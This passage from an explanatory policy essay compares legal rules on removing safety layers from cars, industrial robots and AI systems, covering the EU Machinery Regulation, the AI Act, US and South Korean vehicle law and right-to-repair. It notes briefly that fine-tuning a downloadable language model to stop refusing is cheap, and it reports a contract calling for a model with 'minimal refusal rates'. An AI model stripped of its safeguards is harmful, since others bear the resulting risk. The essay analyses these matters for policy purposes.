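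A guardrail matters only if it is allowed to refuse requests. Biddle obtained a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

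Google reportedly gave up more control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If the report is right, Google's layer could stay installed and hosted while the customer decided how strict it was.

OpenAI's agreement complicates the Department's case against Anthropic. OpenAI claims full discretion over its guardrails and can update them, the same power the memorandum described as a risk at Anthropic. The Department may therefore have objected mainly to Anthropic's contractual limits rather than to its control of the software. Either way, a maker that insists on limits may lose an important customer to one that doesn't.

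### EU rules for machines

The law can require makers to build protection into a product, and it can punish people who remove it. The European Union's main law for industrial robots and other machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from January 20, 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*.

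Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's technical requirements (Annex III), "protection against corruption", requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data, and hardware that gives access to such software, against both accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has, and it must collect evidence of any changes to that software, legitimate or not.

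Section 1.2.1 also requires the machine to keep a record of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. If a safety system relies on software, the machine must also keep data on that system's safety decisions for one year. National authorities can ask for both with a reasoned request. If someone removed a robot arm's filter before an accident, investigators might find the change in these records, but logging would not have prevented the removal.

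Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine generally takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment of whether the machine complies. A factory that rebuilds a robot's control system may therefore need a new assessment. Article 18 exempts non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use, such as a hobbyist who rebuilds a robot's control system at home.

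It is less clear whether simply deleting a safety layer counts as a substantial modification. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or added measures for stability or strength. Deleting a filter certainly increases a risk, but a lawyer could argue either that the machine then needs a new protective device or that it only needs the old one restored.

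The Regulation excludes road vehicles, weapons, machines built for military or police purposes, and research machines that laboratories use temporarily. It therefore does not cover openpilot or many experimental robots.

Other laws protect workers from altered machines. Pilz's *Protection against manipulation* says that defeating safeguards is illegal and punishable in Europe, and that both the maker and the operator of a machine must prevent it. Pilz sells safeguards, and it summarizes the law without citing particular laws. The German surveys suggest that people still defeat safeguards despite the prohibition.

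### The AI Act and people who modify AI systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure or as a safety component in certain products. Article 15 requires these systems to be robust against errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording fits an outside attacker well but is a poor fit for an owner with full rights to the computer, who is neither a third party nor obviously unauthorised.

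Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the original maker's duties if the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Removing a required safety layer would probably qualify. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, so it does little to restrict private owners.

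Most of these rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, 12 months later than planned.

The amendment also changed how the AI Act treats machines. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that negotiators agreed in May that AI in machinery would not have to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the final text made mainly technical changes to that agreement and also amended the Machinery Regulation. For a factory robot, the Machinery Regulation's requirements on corruption and logging are therefore likely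 to matter more than Article 15 of the AI Act. Cars also fall mostly under their own legislation.

Downloadable language models come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats someone who modifies such a model as its new provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests usually takes far less. A person can therefore remove a model's trained safeguards without taking on a provider's duties, although other laws still apply to what they do with it.

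### US and South Korean rules for cars

US federal law (49 U.S.C. § 30122) prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and motor vehicle repair businesses from knowingly making vehicle safety equipment inoperative. It does not cover owners, so a driver who disables a safety device in their own car does not violate it. State law may still prohibit the change or make the driver liable for a crash.

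The rule also protects only equipment, such as seat belts or airbags, that a maker installed to comply with a federal safety standard. No federal standard requires attention monitors in partially automated cars, so even a repair shop that disabled one would probably not break the rule, unless the work also affected equipment that a standard requires. NHTSA used a separate power against the seller of the Autopilot Buddy.

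South Korea is stricter with owners. According to Carscoops, its transport ministry reportedly considers devices that unlock Full Self-Driving illegal under the Automobile Management Act, and drivers who use them could face up to two years in prison or a fine of about $13,000.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Does it reach a private owner who alters their own system? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
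| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, and businesses that substantially modify machines | No, if the machine is for their own use | January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers, business users, and businesses that substantially modify systems | Probably not, for personal use | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| US ban on making equipment inoperative | Vehicle makers, sellers, rental companies and repair shops | No | Already in force |
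| South Korea's Automobile Management Act | People who modify or use modified cars | Yes, according to press reports | Already in force |

The European and American laws in the table leave private owners largely alone. This is easier to defend for a lathe in someone's garage, which mainly endangers its owner, than for a car on a public road. A ban on changes that leave no visible trace would also be hard to enforce. South Korea's penalties are severe, but officials had recorded few cases.

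### Freedom to modify, and the risk to other people

Owners have good reasons to want access to the software in their machines. They may need to repair a car after its warranty ends, or keep a robot working after its maker has gone out of business. If a safety layer has a fault or keeps intervening needlessly, an owner with access can change it instead of putting up with it or switching it off. Published code also lets independent engineers look for mistakes that the maker missed.

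Companies do not always protect the layer better than owners do, as decisions by Uber, DJI and Tesla showed. A rule that only the maker may change the software protects the layer from owners but doesn't stop the maker from weakening it. Carscoops makes a related complaint about Tesla's remote disabling: a company can change what a car does overnight without its owner's consent.

US copyright law generally prohibits breaking digital locks, but since 2015 officials have granted exemptions for diagnosing, repairing and lawfully modifying vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency had objected that owners might use such access to defeat emission controls. The exemptions remove one legal obstacle for owners, but they do not permit anyone to break safety rules.

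The main objection is that other people bear part of the risk. An owner who weakens an attention monitor may accept the danger to themselves, but pedestrians have not agreed to it and usually can't tell which cars have altered software. Copying makes this worse because a developer who publishes a fork without the safety limits can affect every car that installs it, whereas a worker who ties back a machine's guard endangers the people near that one machine.

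Access for repair can also help attackers. In June 2023 NHTSA told carmakers not to comply with a Massachusetts law that gives owners and independent garages remote access to their cars' data systems. The agency feared that hackers could use the same access to control steering or braking in many cars at once. Two months later it accepted a compromise in which repairers connect over a short-range wireless link, so they have to be near the car. This kept much of the benefit for owners and prevented an attacker from using the link to reach a whole fleet from a distance.

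A similar compromise is possible for the safety layer. A maker could publish the layer's code for anyone to examine but build hardware that runs only versions that have passed independent tests. The owner could still change everything in front of the layer. comma.ai makes roughly the same division by encouraging changes to the driving model and restricting changes to the firmware and the driver monitor, but it relies on rules instead of hardware.

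A lock would make the layer harder to remove, but it would also bring back the owner's original complaint. If the maker decides which versions the hardware accepts, it can refuse a legitimate repair or approve a weaker layer of its own. An independent body could instead approve versions from both makers and owners. Authorities or insurers could then require attestation that an approved version is running before a car uses its automation on public roads, and leave owners free to experiment on private land. This scheme would cost money and need a trustworthy approver. It also wouldn't stop someone from fooling the camera with a plastic head, because that doesn't change any software.
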